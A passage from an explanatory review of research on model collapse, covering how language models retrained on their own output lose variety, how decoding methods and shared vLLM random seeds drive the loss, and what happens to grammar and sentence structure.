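The simpler models' largest omission is that a neural network uses the same parameters for all its predictions, rather than storing separate probabilities for each context. Training on one sentence therefore changes what the network predicts in many others. This could protect rare words, because a word missing from one context may keep some probability there through its use elsewhere. It could also spread repetition, since training that strengthens copying in one kind of text might strengthen it in others. Riis doesn't claim that transformers follow the same equations as the simpler models.

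The model that each round starts from also matters. When Le fine-tuned OPT-125m on its own text for ten rounds, starting each time from the original pretrained model, the training text retained 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from random sampling alone. Le suggests that the pretrained model restores words that the latest training text has lost.

Le then tested this idea on abstracts of research papers written after OPT's original training, with 30% human text in every round. In one version, each round started from the pretrained model, and in the other, it continued from the previous round's model. By the later rounds, the continued models were considerably worse at predicting rare words in human text and still getting worse, while the restarted ones had levelled off.

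Some theories don't track probabilities. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a system that sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only valid, new strings. An opponent may mix the system's own earlier outputs into the examples. These outputs do no harm if a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language, but they can make a solvable task impossible if the number needed can differ between languages.

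## What happened when models were trained on their own output for several rounds?

When researchers repeatedly trained real language models on their own output, variety usually fell, as the simple models predict. But much of the gap in variety between model and human text existed before any model had trained on model-written text. The further decline ranged from steep to barely noticeable.

### Church towers and jackrabbits

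In the best-known experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125m on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in blocks of 64 tokens. This lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, using beam search with a width of 5, until it had produced a dataset as large as the original. They continued this cycle of training and generation for nine rounds.

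Every round used the same human-written blocks as openings, so the models were never given their own text to continue. Shumailov and colleagues also carried forward whichever model best predicted a separate set of human-written text, and they note that the damage could be worse in practice.

The experiment had two settings, each run five times. In one, the models trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and received no original text after the start. In the other, they trained for ten epochs, and each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

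The article reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" for models trained without any of the original text. These numbers must be increases in perplexity rather than levels, because the model trained on human text already stood at 34 and the graph runs from 35 to 60. That puts the later models at about 54 to 62. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed one symbol in the theory but left the quoted wording unchanged. With 10% of the original text kept, the graph runs only from 32 to 42, and they call the damage minor. The two settings also differ in the length of training, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

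Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, read the values off the published graph and found that perplexity jumped as soon as a model was trained on model-written text, then levelled off. The increase settled at about 75% of its peak when the training data included no original text, and about 45% when it included some. One likely reason for the levelling off is that beam search already produces text close to the most probable, so later rounds can sharpen it only a little more.

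Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, which was trained on human text, to measure how probable its successors' output was. Over the rounds, the output became more predictable, with more passages that were highly probable under the first model. The later models also made more strange errors, generating some passages so improbable that the first model would never have produced them.

The article illustrates this with an opening passage about who designed medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage on Revival architecture. The fifth-round model listed 24 languages, from English and French to Kazakh and Kyrgyz. The ninth-round model described places with large populations of black-tailed jackrabbits, white-tailed jackrabbits, blue-tailed jackrabbits and red-tailed jackrabbits, and its text broke off at "yellow".

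Both models repeated a pattern rather than a phrase, so neither list is a loop in the strict sense. Something changes with every item, and the list of languages hardly repeats a word. Shumailov and colleagues report that their models' text contained many repeated phrases, but the article gives no rate for each round, and a single example can't show how fast repetition grew.

### Was repetition itself to blame?

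Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0 to find out whether repeated phrases caused the collapse. The usual form of this penalty halves the positive logits of tokens already in the text. In the four-word example from the start, the probability of "all" would fall from 0.44 to 0.30, below that of "the".

The penalty avoided repeats by making the models produce less probable continuations, and models trained on this text did even worse. Perplexity doubled "compared with the original", though it's unclear from the article whether that means the model trained on human text or the same experiment without the penalty. The models were at least as prone to collapse with the penalty as without it.

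This is evidence against the idea that repeated phrases do all the harm and that suppressing them would leave healthy training data, but it doesn't show that repetition is harmless. The penalty applies to every earlier token, including "the", "of" and the name of an article's subject, so it overcorrects and produces text that repeats too little. A model trained on such text should predict human writing badly, whatever effect loops have. A fairer test would replace repetitive passages with natural ones of similar length, as Wang and colleagues did when they repaired model-written answers, and then train models on both versions over several rounds.

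The outcome measured was also perplexity on human text, not repetition. The ablation can't show whether the models' own repetition would have kept growing, because the penalty directly suppressed it.

### A close replication

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeated the experiment with two other models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and the newer SmolLM2 with 360 million. They also used WikiText-2 and nine rounds of model-written text, but with openings and continuations of 256 tokens each and a fresh copy of the pretrained model in every round. Among the decoding methods they tried was beam search with a width of 5, which gave these results:

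| Model | Measure | Trained on human text | After nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Perplexity on human text | 29.25 | 78.06 |
| GPT-2 | Tokens predicted correctly | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-2 | Variety within a text | 16.8 | 10.9 |
| SmolLM2 | Perplexity on human text | 13.36 | 88.90 |
| SmolLM2 | Tokens predicted correctly | 47.9% | 44.0% |
| SmolLM2 | Variety within a text | 6.8 | 2.9 |

The variety score multiplies distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 for a text, so a text with no repeated word pairs scores 100. (The formula as printed would score repetition instead, but the results make sense only if higher scores mean more variety.) Human text scored 88.8. Both models' text was therefore already far more repetitive than human text before the loop began, and the nine rounds removed some of the little variety it had.

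SmolLM2's perplexity rose almost sevenfold, but the share of tokens it predicted correctly fell by only four percentage points. Most of the increase must therefore come from the cases it got wrong, where it gave the correct token far too little probability. A model that had lost the tail of the distribution would behave this way.

Similarity between texts did not track repetition within each text. GPT-2's outputs became more alike, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.62 to 0.68, but SmolLM2's became less alike, with Self-BLEU falling from 0.61 to 0.44, even as each text repeated itself more. Under beam search, most of the decline came early and then it levelled off, as in Mullett's reading of the earlier graph. Under random sampling, the decline was closer to a straight line, and in some cases the text became more varied.

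### Summaries, abstracts and stories

Guo and colleagues measured variety directly. They used OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family as OPT-125m, and gave it three tasks with increasing freedom:

- summarising a news article in about 28 tokens
- completing the abstract of a computational linguistics paper from its title and first sentence
- writing a story of up to 500 tokens from a short prompt on Reddit

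All the models used nucleus sampling combined with a low temperature, but the settings differed by task. Only the first model trained on human text. The table gives distinct-3 as a percentage:

| Task | Temperature | p | Human text | First model | Second model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.3 | 0.1 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| Abstracts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 29.5 |
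| Stories | 0.7 | 0.9 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 38.6 |

In stories, distinct-3 fell by 26.4 points between human text and the first model, but by only 5.6 points over the next five rounds. More than four-fifths of the loss therefore came before any model had trained on model-written text, and reflects the limits of a small model and the way Guo and colleagues sampled from it. For news summaries, most of the loss came in the later rounds, with 19.3 of the 31.9 points lost after the first model. Self-BLEU also points to the later rounds, since the first model's summaries were slightly more varied than the human ones by that measure, and the sixth model's were clearly less varied.

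Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines fastest in the most creative task, which holds for sentence structure but not for these word counts. From the first model to the sixth, distinct-3 fell by 28% for summaries, 39% for abstracts and 13% for stories. Different sampling settings also confound the comparison between tasks. The summaries used nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which keeps only the top word whenever its probability is at least 0.1. This is very close to greedy decoding, while the stories were sampled with much more randomness.

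These scores are pooled, so they also reflect sameness across texts. Abstracts in this field often end with a link to the paper's code or data, and repeated training can amplify this habit. For one paper on machine translation, neither the human abstract nor the first model's version contains a link. The third model's version has three links and the fifth model's has five, along with several statements that the code is available. The addresses all differ, so, as with the jackrabbits, a count of exact copies would miss much of the repetition.

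The range of subjects hardly narrowed. A measure of how much the stories differ in meaning rose from 41.4 for the first model to 42.5 for the sixth, compared with 43.7 for human stories. Each story answered its own human-written prompt, which probably helped to keep the subjects varied. However, Guo and colleagues found that the sentences fitted together less and less well.

Perplexity fell in this experiment, from 14.1 to 2.7 for stories, but rose in the other two. The results don't conflict, because Shumailov, Drayson and their colleagues tested how well each model predicted human text, while Guo and colleagues used perplexity to check how well each model had learned its training data. Text from a language model is easier to learn.

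### Adding fresh human text

Guo and colleagues also tested whether new human stories would slow the decline. They set aside 40% of the human data as the basis for model-written stories and divided the rest into six parts. About one-fifth of each round's training set was human text, taken from a part that no earlier model had seen. Variety still declined nearly as fast. However, the story models lost so little on the word counts after the first round that there was little decline for new text to prevent. New text also couldn't close the initial gap, because even the model trained entirely on human stories had it.

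In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) varied the share of fresh data more systematically. They replaced English with logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a program can check. They trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 true expressions. They then sampled 10,000 new expressions from it at temperature 0.8, trained a new model on them, and continued this way for 50 rounds.

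When each model trained only on its predecessor's output, the expressions became more accurate and less varied. The share of true expressions dropped by about 20% at first but reached 100% by the sixth round. The 10,000 outputs included about 400 different expressions by round 15, fewer than ten by round 21, and just one by round 39. The theory predicts this single outcome, but it arrived much sooner than chance alone would suggest. A temperature of 0.8 favours the most probable outputs in every round, and there were no human-written openings to keep the outputs varied.

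Briesch and colleagues then let the dataset grow, adding a mixture of fresh and model-written expressions in each round and discarding nothing. They measured variety by how many edits it takes, on average, to turn one output into another. Over 50 rounds it fell by:

- about 36% with no fresh data, or with 1%
- 22% with 10% fresh data
- about 11% with 25% fresh data

They conclude that fresh data only slows the decline, and they expect variety to reach zero eventually in every setting. The experiment supports the claim that fresh data slows the decline, but the prediction of zero is doubtful because a constant supply of fresh data keeps some of the original variety in the training set. A model that learned that set well could not end up producing only one output. Most of the results come from one run per setting, though five shorter runs confirmed the decline for training on model output alone.

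*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for English. A 125-million-parameter GPT model was fine-tuned over 50 rounds, using Wikipedia text. Without real data, variety fell almost to zero and the model became steadily worse at predicting human text. With 10% real data, much of the variety survived and the predictions kept improving.

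Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) found in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* that the share of model-written text also mattered. In each of 20 rounds, they picked one of four base models at random, each with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and trained it on 4,000 posts from a growing pool. They then added new posts by the model and by people to the pool. On a large collection of tweets, almost nothing changed when models wrote one-sixteenth of the new posts. The losses grew at one-eighth and one-quarter, then levelled off at one-half, so a half-human mixture did about as badly as one with no new human posts.

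Kovač and colleagues measured how varied the text was in meaning and had a larger model judge its quality, so their results don't show how much the wording repeated. The losses depended on the source of the text. One collection of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, while another lost little of either. Wikipedia text, oddly, lost most when model writing made up an intermediate share of the training data, which the researchers tentatively attribute to an interaction between the models' biases and the human data. In 1,600 further runs on smaller groups of posts, runs that started from higher-quality text tended to lose less.

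### Small models and artificial conditions

The largest models in these replications have about four billion parameters. *Break Step* followed eight models with one to four billion parameters, each starting from its original weights in every round. When every request had its own random draws, five of the models drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three rounds. None lost variety rapidly, and even the incoherent ones kept a high share of distinct four-word sequences. But the sampling included two penalties on repeated tokens, and most of the runs lasted only three rounds, so the result is weak evidence that larger models would avoid repetition without those penalties.

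The evidence on model size is mixed. SmolLM2 has three times as many parameters as GPT-2 and predicted human text better at the start, yet it ended up worse than GPT-2 under beam search and degraded much less under pure sampling. Drayson and colleagues cite other work suggesting that larger models collapse more, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that small student models loop more than large ones. These results are not a sound basis for extrapolating to commercial models, which are far larger and go through further training to become chatbots.

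A more serious limitation is that these experiments trained models only on model output, while developers seldom discard all their human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that language models avoided collapse when each round's output was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. But for the tweets in the experiment by Kovač and colleagues, the losses were about as large when models wrote half of the new text as when they wrote all of it, so the all-synthetic results might still apply to some mixtures. When models wrote one-sixteenth of the new text, 20 rounds made almost no difference, so the dramatic examples of collapse are a poor guide to the effects of a small amount of model-written text.

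## How much of the damage comes from the way the text was sampled?

The best-known multi-round studies used decoding methods that produce heavy repetition even before any retraining. Shumailov and colleagues generated their training text with beam search, and Guo and colleagues sampled their news summaries with settings close to greedy decoding. When Holtzman and colleagues tested beam search on GPT-2, more than a quarter of the texts fell into loops, even though the model had never trained on its own output. A rise in repetition over the rounds could therefore come from training on model-written text in general, or only from training on text generated with these decoding methods. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to run the same training loop with different decoding methods.

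### One loop, six decoding methods

Drayson and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Their beam-search run was one of six versions of the experiment, which differed only in how each model wrote the next model's training text. The table gives each version's variety score before and after nine rounds (human text scores 88.8). It also gives the perplexity on human text after the final round. Perplexity started at about 29.3 for GPT-2 and 13.4 for SmolLM2.

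| Decoding method | GPT-2 variety | GPT-2 final perplexity | SmolLM2 variety | SmolLM2 final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0 → 0.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 90.2 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.8 → 2.9 | 88.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 44.6 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 23.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 48.4 | 82.6 → 57.4 | 19.0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 49.0 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 21.8 |
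| Pure sampling | 94.9 → 99.8 | 58.6 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 14.8 |

Text produced by greedy decoding or beam search had little variety to begin with, so repeated fine-tuning could not remove much. The largest loss over the rounds came at temperature 0.9, even though a single text sampled at that setting barely differs from one produced by pure sampling. Both models lost about 70% of their variety score. That score is the product of three shares of distinct word sequences, so it falls faster than the shares themselves. GPT-2's average share fell from about 96% to 63%.

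In theory, a small reduction in sampling temperature should have a large effect when repeated every round. If each model learned its training text perfectly, the ninth-round model's text would resemble text sampled from the first model at a temperature of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Variety didn't fall in either model under pure sampling, so nine rounds of training on model output increased repetition here only when the decoding method also favoured probable tokens.

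Pure sampling did not prevent other damage, however. GPT-2's perplexity on human text doubled, and its output became highly varied but very unlike human writing. Its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human text, fell from 90 to 7 out of 100, while SmolLM2's fell only from 91 to 84. SmolLM2's perplexity rose by about 76 points with beam search but only 1 with pure sampling, while GPT-2's rose by 49 with beam search and 29 with pure sampling. Therefore, how much of the damage comes from decoding depends on the model.

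The answer also depends on the measure. Of the four random methods, temperature 0.9 left GPT-2 with the lowest perplexity on human text but the most repetitive output, so ranking the methods by perplexity alone could give the wrong order for repetition. The decoding method also changed the direction in which the text drifted. When a third of the training data was human, GPT-2's top-k texts became more predictable to the first model over the rounds, while its purely sampled texts became less predictable.

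Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found a smaller benefit from random sampling. They ran a ten-round training loop with OPT-125m, using beam search to generate the text, then repeated it with sampling at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. When a single model was trained on its own text, a temperature of 0.5 made almost no difference. The two higher temperatures increased perplexity relative to beam search in the early rounds and reduced it by a similar amount later, so the average over all ten rounds barely improved.

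That average doesn't show the late improvement, which may matter more if the loop continues. The design also differed from Drayson and colleagues'. Hodel and West trained each model from its predecessor's weights instead of a fresh pretrained copy, and they used top-k sampling with k = 50 at every temperature, so none of the runs used pure sampling. They did not measure repetition.

Differences in decoding also make studies harder to compare. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* used temperature 1.0 for most of its language-model runs, while Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, so its milder results can't be attributed solely to how it treated old data. This doesn't affect the paper's own comparison between replacing old data and adding to it.

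### Training on the same text more than once

A training loop can make a model more certain of its output even when the sampling is random. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* tested two possible reasons, truncation and repeated passes over the same text. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions in at most 32 tokens each, then trained on its own answers. The researchers tracked its entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, as it wrote. The table shows how much entropy the model lost over four rounds:

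| Sampling at temperature 1.0 | One pass over the answers | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 21% | 60% |
| Full distribution | None | 46% |

Repeated passes did more harm than truncation. The model saw only one sampled answer to each question, so a second pass pulled it further towards that answer and away from other answers it might have given. More training steps alone don't explain the difference. Two passes over a random half of the answers take as many steps as one pass over all of them, and the model still lost about 40% of its entropy when trained that way.

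Truncation also became more severe as the model's probabilities became concentrated on fewer tokens. With the same setting throughout, nucleus sampling kept only the top token, as greedy decoding does, at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds.

The finding of no loss comes from a single run, and the answers were too short to show much repetition. Entropy also doesn't directly measure repetition, though a model that has become more certain has fewer ways to vary its text.

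Long texts can end in loops even at temperature 1.0. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write pieces of at least 3,000 words on the same 40 topics in every round. Each new model started from the previous one's weights and trained for three passes on 40 of the resulting 80 documents. By the sixth round, an essay about the kindness of strangers alternated between two paragraphs about eight times, until it reached the length limit.

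Mitchell had cut every training document at the point where four-word sequences began to repeat, so the models didn't learn these loops by imitating loops in the training text. Training for three passes over a small set of documents may have contributed, given the results for Qwen3-1.7B. But Mitchell varied neither the number of passes nor the decoding method, so we can't tell from this experiment what caused the loops.

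### The same random draws for every text

Two texts sampled at the same temperature can still be linked through the random numbers the software uses. In *Break Step*, Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han show that this kind of link can make models lose variety quickly when they train on their own output. They studied vLLM, a program that runs language models on many prompts at once.

To pick a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. It divides each token's probability by its draw and outputs the token with the highest result. In the four-word example, suppose the draws are 1.1 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.2 for "your" and 1.6 for "that". The results are 0.40, 0.37, 0.75 and 0.05, so "your" is chosen even though its probability is only 0.15. With this method, each token's chance of being chosen is exactly its probability.

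A seed is a number that sets where the generator of these draws starts, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Researchers often fix the seed to make an experiment repeatable. If they send vLLM a batch of prompts with one seed in the shared settings, vLLM creates a separate generator for each prompt but starts them all from that seed. Every text then uses the same draws for its first token, the same draws for its second, and so on.

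A token with a small draw at some step therefore has an advantage at that step in every text. If its probability is p and its draw is x, its chance of winning, averaged over the other tokens' draws, is:

exp(−x(1 − p) / p)

With p = 0.05 and x = 0.05, this is 39%, nearly eight times the token's probability. Each text on its own is still a correct random sample from the model, so nobody could detect the problem by reading just one.

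The link shows when many texts are compared. At step 14, StableLM-2-1.6B wrote "in" in 262 of 800 unrelated texts. Based on how often it wrote the word at other steps, we would expect about five. SmolLM3-3B, which assigns the same number to the token, wrote it at that step in 281 texts.

Liu and Han confirmed the mechanism by reconstructing the random draws from the seed and replaying 24 texts from each of two models. The replay reproduced about 98% of the original tokens, including at least 97% of those that were not the model's most likely token. With draws from a different seed, it reproduced only about 4% of these less likely tokens.

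### How reusing the draws rewards the same phrases

Sharing draws makes texts more alike before any training. Reusing the same draws in the next round turns this similarity into a feedback loop:

1. Some tokens win in many texts because they have small draws at particular steps.
2. Fine-tuning on those texts makes the tokens more probable.
3. In the next round, the same tokens receive the same small draws at the same steps. They now win in even more texts, and fine-tuning strengthens them again.

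Liu and Han describe this with a simplified equation, in which η is the fraction of the gap between a token's probability and its share of the texts that fine-tuning closes:

new p = p + η × (exp(−x(1 − p) / p) − p)

With η = 0.1 and x = 0.05, a token's probability p rises from 0.05 to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.19 over three rounds. The share of texts in which it wins rises from 39% to 58%, 72% and 81%. If the draw changed every round, the token would sometimes gain and sometimes lose, and the average push would be zero.

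The equation doesn't predict which models lose the most variety. Among 13 models that trained together on a shared pool of text, those whose texts shared the most openings at the start tended to keep the most variety after five rounds. With the same η for every model, the equation predicts the opposite. Models must therefore differ in how strongly fine-tuning moves them towards the shared phrases, and Liu and Han don't know why.

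### Four ways to set the seed

To test whether sharing and reuse both matter, Liu and Han ran the loop with every combination of the two. In each round, a model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the results. They then counted the share of different four-word sequences across 800 texts:

| Same seed for every text | Same seeds in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B, start → round 3 | StableLM-3B, start → round 3 |
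|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the texts were sampled with the same seed and the next round reused it. The prompts, temperature and training recipe were the same throughout, so the comparison is strong evidence that the seeds caused the difference.

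The measure pools all 800 texts, so the collapse means the texts became more alike, not that each looped more. In StableLM-2-1.6B, for example, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" occurred in 2 of the 800 texts at the start, 16 after one round, 577 after two and all 800 after three. It makes no sense in most of these contexts, and it spread because sampling kept favouring it.

Seven models from five families quickly lost variety when their texts were sampled with a shared, reused seed. After three rounds, their scores ranged from 0.045 to 0.38, compared with at least 0.98 when every text had its own seed. An eighth model, SmolLM2-1.7B, barely changed, ending at 0.97 even with the shared seed.

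Changing the shared seed every round slows the process but doesn't fully prevent it. In an eight-round run with StableLM-3B, "British Army Chief General" first appeared among the leading phrases in round 4 and reached 14.5% of texts by round 8. In Minitron-4B, the most common four-word phrase rose from 7% of texts in round 7 to 30% in round 8. Liu and Han recommend giving each text its own seed, which removes the link between texts and still lets researchers repeat the experiment.

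### Phrases that remain in the model

Switching to separate seeds after three rounds doesn't undo the effects of the training. Liu and Han sampled again from the third-round StableLM-2-1.6B model in the shared-seed run, this time with a separate seed for each text. The share of different four-word sequences recovered from 0.15 to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46% of them, compared with none without the earlier training.

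After a shared seed has made a phrase common, ordinary training on model output can also spread it to texts that never used that seed. In another experiment, 30% of the texts in each round shared a reused seed, and the rest were seeded separately. After three rounds with StableLM-2-1.6B, "La County Public Access" appeared in 43% of the shared-seed texts and none of the others. With StableLM-3B, favoured phrases did reach the separately seeded texts, mostly after they had become common in the training data. One of them, "Committee will interview three", appeared in 2% of the separately seeded texts in round 3 and 28% in round 5.

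### Low temperature and a published dataset

At temperature 0.7, reusing a shared seed made almost no difference to the loss of variety over six rounds. Liu and Han suggest that a low temperature leaves fewer tokens that are moderately probable in many unrelated texts, so a small draw is less likely to select the same token in all of them.

The low temperature reduced variety by itself, though much more slowly. With separate seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B's variety fell from 0.99 to 0.92 in six rounds at temperature 0.7, but was still 0.999 after five rounds at 1.0. Low temperature amplifies ordinary phrases that already have high probability, whereas a reused seed can amplify nonsense that happens to get favourable random draws. At 0.7, the most common phrase in round 3 was "In addition to being", which appeared in 6.3% of texts, up from 2.0% in round 1.

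The seed problem has also occurred in published research. Kazdan and colleagues, in a peer-reviewed 2025 study of model collapse, trained Gemma-2-27B on its own text. Their code sent vLLM 64 identical empty prompts at a time and asked for 64 texts from each. The version of vLLM they specified uses a different seed for each of a prompt's 64 texts, but repeats the same 64 seeds for every prompt. When Liu and Han ran this kind of request with a small substitute model, only 64 of the 4,096 texts it produced were distinct.

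The released Gemma data fit this pattern. One second-round dataset has 12,531 rows but only 907 different texts, and three-quarters of the rows contain texts that each occur 54 to 60 times. Some other texts occur exactly four times, which the flaw doesn't explain. Liu and Han did not rerun the study with separate seeds, so they can't tell how much the duplicates affected its conclusions.

### How far the seed explanation reaches

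Most runs in *Break Step* lasted only three rounds and used small models with penalties on repeated tokens. Each condition was generally tested only once, although a second seed gave similar results for three models. A filter also removed texts in which too many word pairs repeated, so the near-perfect scores with separate seeds provide little evidence about loops within a text.

A shared seed is also unlikely to have caused the repeated paragraphs that Mitchell found, because it makes different texts alike at the same step, while those paragraphs recurred at different steps of one text. It doesn't directly explain the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues reported either. They generated their training text with ordinary beam search, which makes no random draws, and the bias in that text came from the search itself.

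## Does the grammar suffer too?

In several experiments, models trained repeatedly on their own output came to use a narrower range of sentence structures. Few researchers have checked whether the models also wrote more ungrammatical sentences, so the answer is largely unknown. Most have measured variety or perplexity, and neither can replace a test of grammar.

### Four properties of a text

Grammaticality is whether sentences are well formed, and syntactic diversity is how much their structures differ. Coherence is whether the sentences fit together, and perplexity is how hard a model finds the text to predict. Four invented texts show that these properties can come apart:

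| Text | Grammatical? | Varied structures? | Coherent? | Likely perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is open. The door is open. The door is open. | Yes | No | Yes, but pointless | Low |
| Seven the borrowed quickly of lamp. Under were sing a because. | No | Hard to say | No | Very high |
| The ferry leaves at noon. Has anyone fed the parrot? Copper expands when it gets hot. | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
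| Yesterday she go to the market. There she buy two fish, which her brother cook. | No | Yes | Yes | Moderate |

The first text is a loop with perfect grammar, and the second repeats no word but has no grammar. Perplexity can't distinguish the last two texts. As *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) notes, a model's probabilities mix grammaticality with likelihood. "The nurse fed the piano" is as well formed as "The nurse fed the baby", but a model will give it a much lower probability.

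Human readers can judge grammar, redundancy and coherence separately. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained crowdworkers to mark errors in news paragraphs by people and by four models, and to label each error as one of ten types, including these three. When every model used the same nucleus sampling, incoherence decreased as models grew from GPT-2 to GPT-3, while grammar errors levelled off. People made fewer errors of both types than any of the models.

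### Two ways training could damage grammar

Pure sampling sometimes picks a token that doesn't fit, as in "She handed him the of and left". If such a sentence enters the training text, the next model learns that "of" can follow "the". The error rate would stay level on average if each model only reproduced the errors in its training text, but it grows if each model also adds its own. If every round made another 0.5% of tokens wrong, about one token in 20 would be wrong after ten rounds. This may partly explain why nine rounds of pure sampling left GPT-2's text highly varied but very unlike human writing in the experiment by Drayson and colleagues, though their scores don't isolate grammar.

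Penalties against repetition could also damage grammar. A frequency penalty lowers a token's logit by a fixed amount for each time the token has already occurred. With a penalty of 0.3, six earlier uses of "the" lower its logit by 1.8, which cuts its odds against an unused word to about a sixth of what they were. The model may then write "this", "some" or nothing at all where the sentence needs "the". A model trained on this text can learn the awkward wording and use it even without a penalty. Shumailov and colleagues found that a repetition penalty made their models worse, but they measured perplexity, so the result doesn't show whether grammar was the problem.

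The crowdworkers' marks give some evidence against the second route, at least before any retraining. Under greedy decoding without a penalty, GPT-3's paragraphs contained more marked errors than those of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. With a frequency penalty, GPT-3's paragraphs contained about as few as human paragraphs, the best result of any setting Dou and colleagues tested. But this total covers all kinds of error, so a large drop in redundancy could hide a small rise in bad grammar. The paragraphs were also only 80 to 145 tokens long, so the penalty had little time to build up.

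### Fewer kinds of sentence

Guo and colleagues also measured syntactic diversity in the six-model experiment where they counted repeated phrases. A parser first turned each sentence into a dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. In "The old dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased", and "old" depends on "dog".

They then compared the trees with the Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel, which gives each word in a tree a label and then twice adds the labels of the neighbouring words. Counting the labels shows how often a tree contains small patterns, such as a verb whose object has an adjective. Trees with similar counts are close together. The score is the average distance between pairs of sentences from a random set of 2,000, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means every sentence has the same structure.

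| Task | Human text | First model | Third model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 3.17 | 1.65 | 1.95 | 0.82 |
| Abstracts | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.94 | 4.10 |
| Stories | 4.84 | 4.23 | 2.99 | 1.96 |

For stories, the syntactic diversity score fell from 4.84 in human text to 4.23 after one round and 1.96 after six. Nearly four-fifths of this loss came after the first model, when models were training on model-written text. From the first model to the sixth, the stories lost 54% of their syntactic diversity but only 13% of their distinct-3 score, so counting repeated phrases alone would have missed most of the change.

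The abstracts don't fit this trend. Their score rose above the human level by the third model, and the sixth model still scored higher than the first. Guo and colleagues suggest that human abstracts vary less in structure than the broader text the base model originally trained on.

Stray punctuation may also have raised the score. In the machine translation example, the human abstract ends with two full stops, probably a formatting slip, and the fifth model's version contains runs of six and seven full stops. Guo and colleagues removed punctuation before counting words but left it in for the parser, so the extra full stops could make sentence structures look more varied. Most of the sentences between these runs are well formed.

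Two other studies identify which structures become rarer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained Llama-2-7B for ten rounds on text sampled at temperature 0.8, starting from the original model each time. They tracked 50 sentence patterns. By the tenth round, the rarest quarter retained 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Anna who called", which depend on context to sound natural, were among the first to disappear. Simple statements with a subject, verb and object survived.

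In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Ming Liu (2026) tracked a small GPT-2 over ten rounds of self-training. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Yet common measures of complexity rose. The average depth of the dependency trees went from 3.82 to 5.55, and the share of distinct words in each 100-word stretch went from 89% to 98%. A study of the same texts could therefore report richer or poorer syntax, depending on the measure it used.

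Ming Liu interprets the deeper trees as long chains of loosely connected phrases rather than properly nested clauses. But the number of subordinate clauses per sentence also rose by a third, which doesn't fit that interpretation well. Questions declined partly because all 32 prompts were openings of statements and the text drifted towards essays. In one of the four other models tested, question marks became more common. When Ming Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text in every round instead, the frequencies barely changed, so training alone doesn't explain the shift.

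Text without questions or passives can still be grammatical. One example from the tenth round does contain an error, but it would not show up in any of these counts. The example describes people as hesitant about "how quickly humans can adapt rapidly enough so it can become more dangerous".

### A grammar filter that reduced variety

Guo and colleagues tested whether removing the least grammatical stories from the training text would help. In each round, they scored the stories with a classifier trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, and discarded the lowest-scoring 20% before training the next model. Both syntactic diversity and distinct-3 then declined considerably faster than without the filter, which suggests that ungrammatical sentences were not the main problem.

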